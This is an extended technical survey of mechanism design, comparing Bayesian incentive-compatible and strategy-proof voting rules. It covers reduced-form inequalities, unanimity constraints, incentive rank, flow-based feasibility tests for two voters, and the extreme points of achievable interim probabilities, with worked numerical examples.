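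Economists came to this result through auctions. Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved that a strategy-proof mechanism can match any Bayesian mechanism's interim probabilities of trade and expected payments. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2011), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*, connected the question to the mathematics of monotone functions and showed that a strategy-proof rule can always keep the interim probabilities when there are two alternatives. Replacing a Bayesian rule with a strategy-proof one is useful because voters no longer need to share a prior or trust that everyone else will be honest.

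The replacement may lack other features of the original rule. In the example, it uses a lottery, which the original rule does not, and Yang and Yang show that this is unavoidable with two agents and two alternatives. The equivalence also fails if the rule must respect unanimous votes, as the next section shows.

### Why independence matters

When types are correlated, Q(a) ≥ Q(b) is no longer equivalent to BIC. The first section described a rule for two voters, "a only if the votes differ", that has equal interim probabilities but gives voters a reason to lie. A rule can also satisfy BIC with Q(a) < Q(b). Suppose the number of a-types among three voters is zero, one, two or three with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, as in the earlier example of voters who read the same news. When the votes split, the side with a single vote wins, and an alternative with all three votes wins with probability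 only 0.4.

Under this odd rule, a voter gets their way with probability 0.373 by voting honestly and 0.347 by lying. An a-type assigns probability 0.6 to the other two voters also being a-types. In that case, a wins with probability 0.4 if the voter is honest, but b is certain to win if the voter lies, because b then has the single vote. Lying helps only when the other two are of different types, which an a-type expects with probability 0.267. It then raises the chance of a winning from 0 to 1, but this expected gain of 0.267 is smaller than the expected loss of 0.293 from the other cases. The rule is therefore BIC. However, its reduced form is (0.373, 0.627), and Q(a) is below Q(b), so no strategy-proof rule can produce it.

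Gershkov and colleagues cite a 1988 auction example by Crémer and McLean in which bidders' types are correlated. In that example, a BIC mechanism can extract the buyers' whole gain from trade, but no strategy-proof mechanism can.

### A tunnel, a bridge or neither

Independence is not enough with three alternatives. Gershkov and colleagues give an example in which two agents decide whether to build a tunnel, a bridge or nothing. Each agent is a low or a high type with equal probability. The parameter that measures how strongly a type affects the value of the bridge, relative to the tunnel, can be set to 1, so that high types gain the same extra amount from either project. Agents can also make payments. The rule is:

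| Types | Tunnel | Bridge | Something built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| One low, one high | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both high | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Incentives depend on the last column. A low type expects something to go ahead with probability 0.3 and a high type with probability 0.4. Because the probability rises with the type, suitable payments make the rule Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC). It is not strategy-proof, because for an agent facing a low type, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 if its own type is high rather than low.

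No strategy-proof rule can match the interim probabilities of both projects. For a low type, the tunnel has average probability 0.05, so its probability is at most 0.1 at a profile with one low and one high type. For a high type, the bridge has average probability 0.05, so its probability at the same profile is also at most 0.1. The probability that something is built there is therefore at most 0.2. But under a strategy-proof rule, the probability that something is built cannot fall when the other agent's type rises, so at the mixed profile it must be at least the low type's average of 0.3.

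Gershkov and colleagues succeed by preserving less than the full reduced form. Their replacement rule builds something with probability 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45, depending on whether zero, one or two agents are high types. Every type expects the same utility as before, and averaged over all profiles, each project is as likely as before. But the probability that a given type gets a given project can change. A low type, for example, now gets the tunnel with probability 0.225 instead of 0.05. Agents do not mind this, but a designer might if she cares about people outside the group or about future users with tastes similar to those of present users.

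Gershkov and colleagues show by example that the theorem guaranteeing such replacements can fail if a type is more than a single number, if utility is not linear in the type, or if utility also depends on the other agents' types. In an auction of two identical items, where a type consists of one value for the first item and another for the second, the best BIC mechanism earns the seller 191/45 and the best strategy-proof one earns 190/45, about half a percent less. When a bidder's value also depends on the other bidder's information, the corresponding loss of surplus in their example is about 2%.

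### Incentive rank

Whitmeyer asks which utilities guarantee that every BIC mechanism has a strategy-proof counterpart with the same interim utilities and the same expected total surplus. He fixes a finite list of types, a finite list of prizes and the value u(t, x) of each prize x to each type t, without assuming a form for u. A prize is whatever an agent receives from the decision, and one decision can bring different prizes to different agents. The counterpart must exist however everything else varies, including the number of agents, the alternatives and the probabilities of the types, as long as types are independent.

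His answer is that this holds if and only if the utilities have the form

u(t, x) = M(t) f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

The term m(t) depends only on the type and g(x) only on the prize, so neither makes types differ in how much they prefer one prize to another. Those differences come only from the product M(t) f(x), where f places every prize on a common scale and M(t) is the weight that type t gives to this scale.

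The **incentive rank** measures how far utilities are from this form. To find it, we fix one type and one prize as baselines. For every other type and prize, we compute the type's gain from swapping the baseline prize for the other one, minus the baseline type's gain from the same swap. The incentive rank is the rank of the matrix of these differences, meaning its number of linearly independent rows. The formula above holds exactly when the rank is 0 or 1.

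Suppose the baseline type does not care about either project and the baseline prize is that nothing gets built. The other two types might have the following values:

| | Tunnel | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Second type | 1 | 2 |
| Third type, version A | 2 | 4 |
| Third type, version B | 2 | 1 |

In version A, the third type differs from the second only in caring twice as much, so the rank is 1. In version B, the third type prefers the tunnel and the second prefers the bridge, so no single scale can describe both types and the rank is 2.

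The table has only one column when there are two prizes and only one row when there are two types, so its rank is at most 1 in either case. A vote between two alternatives is therefore always safe, however many types there are. This agrees with the result for symmetric rules.

When the rank is at most 1, the proof merges all types with the same weight M, because they order reports in the same way. It then applies the theorem of Gershkov and colleagues to the merged types and has each original type behave like its merged type.

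For rank 2, Whitmeyer builds a counterexample with two agents, three equally likely types numbered 0, 1 and 2, and three alternatives with the same numbers. To agent 1, every alternative is worth 0 as type 0. As type 1 the alternatives are worth 0, 1 and 2, and as type 2 they are worth 0, −1 and 1. Agent 2 values everything at the exact opposite of what agent 1 would with the same type. The mechanism chooses these alternatives:

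| | Agent 2 is type 0 | Agent 2 is type 1 | Agent 2 is type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is type 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 is type 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 is type 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At every profile this choice maximises the agents' combined utility, which averages 2/3. When the types are 1 and 2, agent 1 pays 2. When both are type 2, agent 1 pays 1 and agent 2 pays 2. There are no other payments.

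When agent 1 is type 1, reporting honestly gives a payoff of 2, 0 or −1, depending on agent 2's type, which averages 1/3. Reporting type 0 or type 2 also gives 1/3 on average, so an agent 1 who doesn't know agent 2's type has no reason to lie. But if agent 1 knew that agent 2 was type 2, they would rather report type 0, which leads to the same alternative without the payment of 2.

Whitmeyer shows that a strategy-proof mechanism with the same interim utilities has a total surplus of at most 5/9. The proof adds up four of the incentive constraints for each agent, which under strategy-proofness must hold separately for each type of the other agent. With the interim utilities fixed, these sums limit how often the mechanism can choose the alternatives that create the surplus. Other payments can make the efficient choices in the table strategy-proof, for example by having each agent pay for the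 loss they impose on the other. But these payments would change the interim utilities, making agent 1's type 1 better off than types 0 and 2 by 1 on average, instead of by 1/3.

Any three types and three prizes with rank 2 can reproduce this example. Whitmeyer builds alternatives that give the agents slightly different lotteries over the three prizes, so that the differences in utility follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. If there are more types, he gives them small probabilities, so the gap in surplus remains.

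With three or more types and three or more prizes, utilities of rank 1 form a set of volume zero among all possible utilities, so a small random change to the values in version A of the table would almost surely raise the rank to 2. Under the theorem, rank 2 means only that the replacement fails in some setting with those types and prizes, so a designer may still find a strategy-proof counterpart for a particular mechanism.

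## Rules that must respect unanimity

The rules considered so far may choose b even when every voter wants a. A coin toss does so half the time, and minority rule always does. Lang and Mishra therefore study **unanimous** rules, which choose a when all voters are a-types and b when all are b-types. For a symmetric rule, this means q(n) = 1 and q(0) = 0. Unanimity fixes the outcome at two profiles, but an interim probability averages over many.

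### Three voters: four corners instead of eight

For three voters with independent, equally likely types, unanimity leaves only q1 and q2 free, and the formulas for the reduced form become

Q(a) = (1 + q1 + 2q2)/4 and Q(b) = (2q1 + q2)/4.

In the eight-sided figure for this case, each of the four numbers q0 to q3 moved the point by a fixed step. Now the step for q3 is compulsory and the step for q0 is forbidden. Every unanimous rule therefore starts at (1/4, 0) and can add only the steps for q1 and q2. The achievable set is a parallelogram with these corners:

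| (Q(a), Q(b)) | a wins when the number of a-types is | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 0) | 3 | majority, quota 3 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 2 or 3 | simple majority |
| (1, 3/4) | 1, 2 or 3 | majority, quota 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 or 3 | odd-number rule |

It covers 3/16 of the unit square, compared with 5/8 for all symmetric rules.

Without the unanimity requirement, the point (1/2, 1/2) lies inside the figure, and many rules produce it, including a coin toss. Among unanimous rules, only the odd-number rule produces it, because the two formulas require q1 + 2q2 = 1 and 2q1 + q2 = 2, whose only solution is q1 = 1 and q2 = 0.

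That rule is BIC but not strategy-proof, and no unanimous, strategy-proof rule has the same reduced form. A monotone rule can have Q(a) = Q(b) only if it chooses a with the same probability at every count. The only such rule with this reduced form is the coin toss, which is not unanimous.

Unanimity blocks the step-by-step adjustment from the previous section. Under the odd-number rule, a vote for a wrongly changes the outcome from a to b when the other two voters disagree. To correct this without changing the averages, a designer has to weaken the effect of the same vote somewhere else. The only other cases are when those two voters agree, and each involves a unanimous profile, where the outcome can't change.

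For three voters, subtracting one formula from the other gives Q(a) − Q(b) = (1 + q2 − q1)/4, so a unanimous rule is strategy-proof exactly when this gap is at least 1/4. Such rules fill half of the parallelogram, and the replacement fails on the other half. With n voters and equally likely types, the threshold is 1/2^(n−1), because the unanimous strategy-proof rules are the mixtures of quotas 1 to n, and the gap is smallest, at 1/2^(n−1), for the two extreme quotas. For ten voters the threshold is 1/512, so the replacement fails only for rules under which a voter's type barely changes their chance of getting a.

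### The inequalities for any number of voters

The project that costs j, which gave the inequalities for symmetric rules, also gives them for unanimous ones. The upper limits on its expected net benefit stay the same, because building whenever at least j voters are a-types already respects unanimity. (For a free project, it makes no difference to the net benefit whether the group builds when nobody wants it.)

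The lower limits rise. The worst rule builds the project when fewer than j voters want it, which includes the case where nobody does, and rejects it when everyone wants it. Unanimity forbids both. Not building for zero supporters avoids an expected loss of jB(0), and building for n supporters adds an expected gain of (n − j)B(n). The lower limit becomes

(n − j)πQ(a) − j(1 − π)Q(b) ≥ −Σ_{k≤j} (j − k)B(k) + jB(0) + (n − j)B(n).

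Lang and Mishra prove that a unanimous symmetric rule can produce a pair if and only if the pair satisfies these lower limits and the old upper limits for every j from 0 to n. For three voters with independent, equally likely types, they reduce to

- 1/2 ≤ 2Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 5/4
- −1/2 ≤ Q(a) − 2Q(b) ≤ 1/4

The inequalities for j = 0 and j = n follow from the others.

The new terms grow with the chance that everyone agrees, so unanimity restricts a designer most when voters' types are strongly correlated. In the earlier example of three voters who read the same news, the achievable share of the unit square falls from 0.89 to 0.05.

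Any weights that single out a corner still make a's total points rise or fall steadily with the number of a-types. When that number is between 1 and n − 1, the best unanimous rule chooses a if the total is positive and b if it is negative. At 0 and n, it chooses the alternative all voters prefer. The corners are therefore the qualified majorities with quotas 1 to n and the anti-majorities altered to respect unanimity. An altered anti-majority with quota j chooses a when the number of a-types is between 1 and j − 1, and also when it is n. With quota 1 it is the same rule as the majority with quota n, and with quota n it is the same as the majority with quota 1. That leaves 2(n − 1) different corners, provided that every count has positive probability. A committee of ten has 18 corners, compared with 22 without the unanimity requirement.

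Requiring unanimity also breaks a tie from the previous section. For a committee of five that expected four a-types and one b-type, the rule that chooses a only when all five members vote for it tied with some mixtures of that rule and "always b". Unanimity excludes these mixtures because they sometimes choose b when all five members want a.

Unanimity is a weak efficiency requirement, since even the odd-number rule satisfies it, and that rule overrules the majority whenever the voters disagree. Lang and Mishra contrast unanimity with interim efficiency, the stronger requirement that Azrieli and Kim used. Only qualified majorities satisfy interim efficiency among symmetric BIC rules.

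### When every unanimous rule is BIC

With three voters and independent types, every symmetric unanimous rule is BIC, whatever the value of π. With four voters and equally likely types, this is no longer true. The six corners are:

| a wins when the number of a-types is | Q(a) | Q(b) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 0 | yes |
| 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | yes |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 7/8 | 1/2 | yes |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 7/8 | yes |
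| 1, 2 or 4 | 5/8 | 3/4 | no |
| 1 or 4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | no |

Under the last rule, an a-type who votes honestly gets a if none or all of the other three voters are a-types, which has probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. If the same voter votes for b instead, a wins when exactly one of the others votes for a, which has probability 3/8.

For independent types, Lang and Mishra give an exact condition on the prior. Every symmetric unanimous rule is BIC if and only if, for each j from 1 to n − 1,

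C(n − 1, j − 1) ≤ r^(n−j) + r^(1−j), where r = π/(1 − π).

Multiplying both sides by π^(j−1)(1 − π)^(n−j) turns the left side into the probability that exactly j − 1 of the other n − 1 voters are a-types, and the right side into the probability that the others all agree. So the others must be at least as likely to be unanimous as to split in any particular proportion.

Under an altered anti-majority with quota j between 2 and n − 1, switching one vote from b to a changes the outcome in only three situations. The winner changes from b to a if the others all vote for b or all vote for a, and from a to b if exactly j − 1 of the others vote for a. Voting honestly is optimal on average if the first two situations are together at least as likely as the third. Under independence, BIC depends only on the reduced form, so if all the corners pass this test, so does every mixture of them, and hence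 every unanimous rule.

With three voters, the other two agree with probability π² + (1 − π)² and disagree with probability 2π(1 − π). The difference, (2π − 1)², is never negative and is zero at π = 1/2, so the odd-number rule has Q(a) = Q(b) there.

With four voters, the condition holds only if π is below about 0.26 or above about 0.74. For larger groups, the limits are very close to 1/n and 1 − 1/n, so one of the two alternatives, a or b, must have at most about one expected supporter. In most committees, then, unanimity alone does not make honest voting optimal.

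Lang and Mishra also state a condition for correlated types, which holds if the voters are likely enough to be unanimous. It guarantees that the corner rules are BIC, but not that all unanimous rules are. Their proof replaces each unanimous rule with a mixture of corner rules that has the same reduced form, but when types are correlated, two rules can share a reduced form although only one is BIC.

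A counterexample needs four voters, because with three voters all four unanimous rules that never randomise are corners. Let the probabilities of zero to four a-types be 0.17, 0.32, 0.02, 0.32 and 0.17. This prior satisfies the condition, and all six rules in the table are BIC under it. Now take the rule that chooses a exactly when two or four voters vote for it, which is unanimous but not a corner. An honest a-type gets a if one or three of the others are a-types, which has probability 0.02 + 0.34 = 0.36. An a-type who votes for b gets a if exactly two of the others are a-types, which has probability 0.48, so the rule is not BIC.

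### Other requirements on single profiles

A designer can use the inequalities above to check whether some unanimous rule produces Q, but can't tell from Q alone whether a given rule is unanimous. To handle other requirements on single profiles the same way, the designer must build them into the definition of the achievable set.

The general test with weights can include a unanimity requirement by replacing the set of all possible outcomes at each profile with the set of permitted ones, including lotteries. If every permitted set is closed and convex, the separating-hyperplane argument still works, and the upper bound on the weighted sum becomes the expected value of the highest permitted score.

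For example, if choosing a scores −2 points for each a-type and 1 for each b-type among three voters, the totals are 3, 0, −3 and −6 for zero to three a-types. An unrestricted rule can choose a when the total is 3 and avoid it when the total is negative, for an average of 3/8. A unanimous rule cannot choose a when all three voters are b-types and must choose it when all three are a-types, so its best average is −3/4. Multiplying this bound by 2/3 gives Q(b) − 2Q(a) ≤ −1/2, which defines one of the four sides of the parallelogram.

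*Greedy Allocations and Equitable Matchings* (2022) starts with a separate set of permitted allocations at each type profile. For auctions, Che and colleagues allow upper and lower limits on how much groups of bidders receive, and *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) extends Border's condition to cases where the number of objects and the list of eligible bidders depend on the profile. The extension replaces the right side of Border's inequality, the probability that some bidder has a distinguished type, with the expected value of the smaller of the number of objects and the number of eligible bidders with distinguished types at each profile.

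Fairness is another such requirement. Suppose that two bidders are each high or low with equal probability, and that the seller must never give either of them more than a 2/3 chance of the object at any profile. The pair Q(H) = 0.6 and Q(L) = 0.4 satisfies Border's inequalities, and both numbers are below 2/3. But if the auction treats bidders alike, a high bidder wins with probability at most 1/2 against another high bidder and at most 2/3 against a low bidder. These cases are equally likely, so a high bidder's overall chance is at most 7/12, or about 0.58, and no auction that meets both conditions can produce the pair.

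Budget balance is different, because payments are easier to rearrange than probabilities. Suppose two neighbours are each equally likely to be a high or a low type, independently, and that a high type should pay 3 on average and a low type receive 3. If each payment depended only on the neighbour's own type, two high types would leave a surplus of 6 and two low types a deficit of 6. If instead a high type pays 6 to a low type when the types differ, and nobody pays when they are the same, a high type still pays 3 on average, a low type still receives 3, and the budget balances at every profile.

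Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, prove that if types are independent and people decide whether to take part at the interim moment, a budget that balances on average is as good as one that balances at every profile, so a designer can check the budget from the averages after all. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) uses a similar correction and points out that it relies on independence and can leave someone worse off at a particular profile than if they had stayed out. If the two neighbours always had the same type, each would pay 3 whenever both were high, and no rearrangement could remove the surplus of 6. Even with independent types, a high type who gains 4 from the project would accept an average payment of 3 but regret having to pay 6.

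Gershkov and colleagues show that if every type expects to gain from taking part in a BIC mechanism, their strategy-proof replacement leaves nobody worse off for taking part at any profile. The replacement sets new payments for each profile, so it cannot be used in a vote without payments.

A designer has fewer mechanisms to choose from when the budget and participation constraints must both hold at every outcome. Jarman and Meisner (2017), in *Ex-post Optimal Knapsack Procurement*, study a buyer who chooses among projects whose costs only their owners know. The buyer must stay within a fixed budget and never leave an owner with a loss, so it can't charge the owners of rejected projects to cover overspending on the projects it accepts.

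## Two voters with many types or many alternatives

When there are only two voters, a simple test decides which interim probabilities are achievable, even if the rule favours one voter and each voter has many types. More types let a designer take account of how strongly people feel. Suppose two partners in a firm decide whether to open a second office (a) or not (b). Each is equally likely to be cool, mild or keen about it, independently of the other. A rule is then a table with the probability of a at each pair of types. One such rule scores the types −1, 0 and 1, opens the office if the total is positive, and tosses a coin if it is zero:

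| Partner 1 | Partner 2 cool | Partner 2 mild | Partner 2 keen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Mild | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Keen | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | |

The row averages are partner 1's interim probabilities of a, and the column averages are partner 2's. If some types are more likely than others, the averages are weighted by the types' probabilities. The problem is to find which row and column averages a table with entries between 0 and 1 can have.

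### A flow between the two voters' types

Let m1(A) be the probability that voter 1's type is in the set A and a wins. It equals the sum of Pr(s) × Q_1(s) over the types s in A, so the interim probabilities determine it. Let m2(B) be the corresponding probability for a set B of voter 2's types.

The problem can be represented as a flow network with a pipe from every type of voter 1 to every type of voter 2. The flow through a pipe is the probability that this pair of types occurs and a wins, so it cannot exceed the prior probability of the pair. A source supplies m1(s) to each type s of voter 1, and each type t of voter 2 sends m2(t) to a sink. A rule with the required interim probabilities exists exactly when total supply equals total demand and the pipes can carry the full supply to the sink.

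By the max-flow/min-cut theorem, which also gave the proof for auctions, it gets through unless some cut has too little capacity. A cut leaves a set A of voter 1's types and a set B of voter 2's types on the source's side. It has to close the supply to the types outside A, the pipes from A to types outside B, and the pipes from B to the sink. The capacity of the closed pipes must be at least the total supply, which gives

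m1(A) − m2(B) ≤ Pr(voter 1 is in A and voter 2 is not in B).

The interim probabilities are achievable if and only if the totals agree and this inequality holds for all A and B. The inequality must hold because, if a wins while voter 1 is in A, then voter 2 is either in B, which has probability at most m2(B), or outside B.

Suppose the partners want a keen partner to get the office always, a mild one half the time, and a cool one never. The totals agree at 1/2. But with A = {keen} and B = {cool}, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so no rule can produce these probabilities. For the averages in the table, the left side is 5/18 − 1/18 = 2/9, which equals the right side.

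The argument uses only the prior probabilities of pairs of types, so it also holds when types are correlated. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.4 for each agreement and 0.1 for each disagreement, suppose an a-type should get a with probability p and a b-type with probability 1 − p. If A is voter 1's a-type and B is voter 2's b-type, then p − 1/2 ≤ 0.4, so p can be as high as 0.9. Under independence the limit was 3/4. A rule that follows the voters when they agree and tosses a coin otherwise reaches the limit under both priors.

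The test goes back to a 1965 theorem by Strassen, in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. Lang (2016), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, used the flow argument to derive the test for voting.

With ten types per voter, there are 2^20 pairs of sets, about a million, but if types are independent, eleven checks are enough. For a given B, the inequality is hardest to satisfy when A contains exactly the types s for which Q_1(s) exceeds the probability that voter 2 is outside B. For a given A, it is hardest to satisfy when B contains the types of voter 2 whose chance of a is below the probability of A. One can therefore rank voter 2's types by their chance of a, let B be the k lowest types for k = 0, 1, ..., 10, and check each B with the A that makes the inequality hardest to satisfy.

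### Chances that equal the type

Let the types x and y now be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with higher types more in favour of a. Suppose we want each voter's interim probability of a to equal their type, so that Q_1(x) = x and Q_2(y) = y. Choosing a when x + y > 1 achieves this, because y exceeds 1 − x with probability x.

No other rule does. To see this, give a the score x + y − 1, and b zero. Any rule with these interim probabilities has the expected score

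E[x²] + E[y²] − 1/2 = 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

The highest expected score any rule can reach is the average of max(0, x + y − 1), which is also 1/6. A rule reaches it only by choosing a whenever the score is positive and b whenever it is negative.

More voting rules can achieve the same target if the types are less spread out. For example, if types are uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, choosing a with probability x + y − 1/2 works, because this number always lies between 0 and 1 and its average over y is x. With types between 0 and 1, the formula would give impossible probabilities such as 3/2.

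Gutmann and colleagues studied this problem for any two independent quantities between 0 and 1, and applied their results to tomography and baseball. In tomography, one reconstructs the inside of an object from its totals along straight lines, much as one reconstructs a table from its row and column averages. In baseball, x can be a batter's average and y the average a pitcher allows, and the problem is to find the chance of a hit when the two meet.

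A more demanding target gives each voter a exactly when their type exceeds 1/2. No voting rule can produce it, because both voters would have to be dictators and they disagree half the time. The target fails the test when A is the upper half of voter 1's types and B is the lower half of voter 2's, since 1/2 − 0 is more than 1/4.

The same two sets show how much influence the voters can share. Let voter i's chance of a be (1 + g_i)/2 in the upper half of their types and (1 − g_i)/2 in the lower half. The inequality becomes

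g_1 + g_2 ≤ 1.

If voter 1 is a dictator, g_1 is 1 and voter 2's type cannot have a positive effect. A rule that lets voter 1 decide with probability g_1, and voter 2 otherwise, reaches the limit.

### The most extreme chances the other voter can have

When each voter's chance of a rises with their type, a single family of inequalities is enough. Keep the types independent and express them as ranks, so that they are uniform. Let q_1(x) and q_2(y) be the two voters' chances of a, and let A be voter 1's types above a cutoff x. For each type y of voter 2, the rule can place at most q_2(y) in the strip where voter 1 is above the cutoff, because that is the type's entire chance of a. It can also place no more than 1 − x there, the width of the strip. Hence, for every cutoff x,

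∫ from x to 1 of q_1(z) dz ≤ ∫ from 0 to 1 of min(q_2(y), 1 − x) dy,

with equality at x = 0, where it says that the totals agree. These conditions are also sufficient, by a theorem of Gutmann and colleagues that Yang and Yang state in terms of majorization.

To get the majorization form, fix voter 2's chances and choose a whenever x > 1 − q_2(y). Voter 2's type y then gets a with probability q_2(y), as required, and the rule concentrates a on voter 1's highest types as much as possible. Under this rule, voter 1's chances are

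q̂_2(z) = 1 − q_2⁻¹(1 − z),

where q_2⁻¹ is the inverse function of q_2. Yang and Yang call this function the conjugate of q_2. The pair is achievable exactly when q̂_2 majorizes q_1, meaning that voter 1's chances have the same average as q̂_2 and are at most as spread out.

For example, if voter 2's chance of getting a is 1/4 + y/2, the rule chooses a when x > 3/4 − y/2. Voter 1's chance is then 0 for types below 1/4, 2x − 1/2 for types between 1/4 and 3/4, and 1 for types above 3/4. A flatter function with the same average, such as q_1(x) = x, is also achievable. If voter 2's chance is always 1/2, the conjugate jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, so voter 1 can be a dictator.

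### Corners that only one rule can produce

Yang and Yang use these results to find the extreme points of the set of achievable pairs in which both chances rise with the type. They prove that a pair is an extreme point if and only if a deterministic monotone rule produces it. Such a rule never randomises, and if it chooses a at some pair of types, it also chooses a at all higher pairs. No other rule of any sort produces the same extreme point, except rules that differ only at profiles with total probability zero.

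The scoring argument for x + y − 1 extends to every deterministic monotone rule. Such a rule chooses a when x is above a boundary that falls as y rises. Since voter 2's type y gets a with probability q_2(y), the boundary is at 1 − q_2(y). The score for choosing a is x + q_2(y) − 1, which is positive where the rule chooses a and negative where it chooses b, so this rule alone has the highest expected score. The score is the sum of a term for x and a term for y, so its expected value depends only on the interim probabilities. Any rule with the same interim probabilities therefore has the same expected score and must make the same choices.

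Conversely, suppose that a pair is an extreme point. Some monotone rule produces it, as explained in the section on quotas. One can carry out this rule by drawing a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and choosing a when the rule's probability of a is at least r. Each r gives a deterministic monotone rule, so the pair is a mixture of the pairs that these rules produce. Because the pair is an extreme point, the deterministic rules must all produce the pair itself.

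This limits which properties a rule that replaces a BIC one can have. The replacement can be strategy-proof if types are independent, as the section on quotas showed. Gutmann and colleagues prove that if types are also continuous, there is a replacement that uses no lotteries. Yang and Yang show that with two agents, there is in general no replacement that is both strategy-proof and deterministic. Two mechanisms are payoff-equivalent if every type expects the same utility from both and the total expected surplus is the same. A BIC mechanism is payoff-equivalent to a deterministic strategy-proof mechanism only if the two choose the same alternative at almost every profile.

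The model allows payments and assumes that utility is linear in a one-dimensional type. The rate at which an agent's expected utility changes with their type then depends only on the probability of each alternative, so payoff-equivalent mechanisms have the same interim probabilities. A deterministic strategy-proof mechanism is monotone if we order each agent's types by how much they favour a. Its interim probabilities are therefore an extreme point, which only one rule can produce.

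The earlier auction in which two bidders should each win half the time, whatever their type, is an example of this conflict. So is a vote in which every type should get a with probability 1/2. No deterministic strategy-proof rule produces these probabilities, because they are a mixture of those produced by "always a" and "always b".

The designer may need lotteries again when there is one additional constraint that is linear in the interim probabilities, such as a budget that must balance on average. Each new corner is a mixture of at most two deterministic monotone rules, one of which chooses a wherever the other does. Yang and Yang prove that the two rules differ only on a rectangle of types. In a sale between one buyer and one seller, for instance, the designer needs to randomise on at most one rectangle of values and costs, with the same probability throughout, whatever weights the designer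 puts on the welfare of different types.

### Several public alternatives

In the package exchange that motivates Lang's 2022 paper, two people each own one object. They can both keep their own, they can swap, the first can end up with both, or the second can. If a person values the two objects together at more than the sum of their separate values, a separate lottery for each object is not enough, and one has to treat the four outcomes as four public alternatives.

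Lang's thesis works out such a case. Each person is equally likely to be a low or a high type, and values keeping their own object, or having none, at zero. Owning both objects is worth 1 to a low type and 2 to a high type, while a swap is worth −1 to a low type and 1 to a high type. Tossing a coin for both objects gives a low type an expected utility of 1/2 and a high type 1. The incentive-compatible rule with the highest total expected utility swaps the objects if both people are high types, gives both objects to the high type if there is only one, and tosses a coin for both objects if both people are low types. It gives a low type an expected utility of 1/4 and a high type 3/2.

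The flow argument is harder to apply here because each pipe has to carry several alternatives at once, and they share its capacity. Lang solves the problem when at least one of the two voters has only two types. Suppose voter 1's types are s and s′. Voter 2's interim probabilities determine the probability that voter 2 has type t and alternative k wins. Any part of this probability that does not arise when voter 1 is s must arise when voter 1 is s′. The designer therefore only has to choose the outcomes for s, and can do so with a single flow from the alternatives to voter 2's types. The capacity of the pipe from k to t is the probability that t occurs and k wins.

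For any group G of alternatives, the winner either belongs to G or does not, so the earlier inequality applies. By Lang's theorem, if types are independent, the interim probabilities are achievable if and only if they satisfy this inequality for every group.

With three alternatives, every group is a single alternative or everything except one, so it is enough to test each alternative against the rest. With four, pairs matter too. Suppose two friends choose among two comedies and two dramas, and each is independently equally likely to want a comedy or a drama. A friend who wants a comedy should see each comedy with probability 1/2 and never a drama, and the reverse for a friend who wants a drama. Each film passes on its own, since a rule could show it exactly when both friends want its genre, and a friend who wants that genre would then see it with probability 1/2. But the two comedies fail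 as a group, because each friend would always have to get the genre they want, which is impossible when they want different genres.

### Three types, three alternatives

Testing groups is no longer enough when both voters have three types and there are three alternatives. Suppose the nine pairs of types are equally likely and the target is:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, type 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
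| Voter 1, type 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Voter 1, type 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Voter 2, type 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Voter 2, type 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Voter 2, type 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

No rule produces the target, although each alternative's probabilities can be achieved on their own. X must never win when either voter has type 1. It must win two thirds of the time when voter 1 has type 3, so it wins at the profiles (3, 2) and (3, 3). Winning at (3, 3) already gives X its full probability when voter 2 has type 3, so when voter 1 has type 2, X must win at (2, 2). X therefore wins only at (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The same reasoning puts Y at (1, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), and Z at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). But then both Y and Z would have to win at (1, 1), and nothing would win at (1, 2).

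The general test with weights does reject the target. Let an alternative earn 1 point from a type that should get it with probability 2/3, 0 from a type that should get it with probability 1/3, and −1 from a type that should never get it. Under the target, the winner would earn 4/3 points on average. But the highest total any alternative can earn is 2 points at three of the nine type profiles, 1 point at another three and 0 at the rest, so no voting rule can give the winner more than 1 point on average.

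These weights are all −1, 0 or 1. In the thesis, Lang shows that such weights are enough for two voters and two alternatives, but leaves open whether they are enough when there are more alternatives. There is no general max-flow/min-cut theorem for flows of several goods that share the same network capacity.

### More than two voters

The pipes also fail with three voters, even for two alternatives, because each profile connects three types and a pipe has only two ends. Yang and Yang's result on extreme points is also weaker with three voters. Deterministic monotone rules still produce every extreme point of the set of monotone interim probabilities, but some of these rules produce points that are not extreme.

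Suppose four voters have independent types, each equally likely to be a or b, and a wins if voters 1 and 2 both want it or voters 3 and 4 both do. Every a-type then gets a with probability 5/8 and every b-type with probability 1/4. Pairing voter 1 with voter 3 or voter 4 instead gives the same probabilities, so three different deterministic monotone rules share one reduced form. That reduced form is also a mixture of two others, since it results from requiring at least two votes for a with probability 1/3 and at least three with probability 2/3. The scoring argument fails here because no sum of separate points for the four voters is positive exactly when this rule chooses a. The total would have to be positive when only voters 1 and 2, or only voters 3 and 4, want a, and zero or less when only 1 and 3, or only 2 and 4, want it. But the first two totals always have the same sum as the last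 two, so this is impossible.

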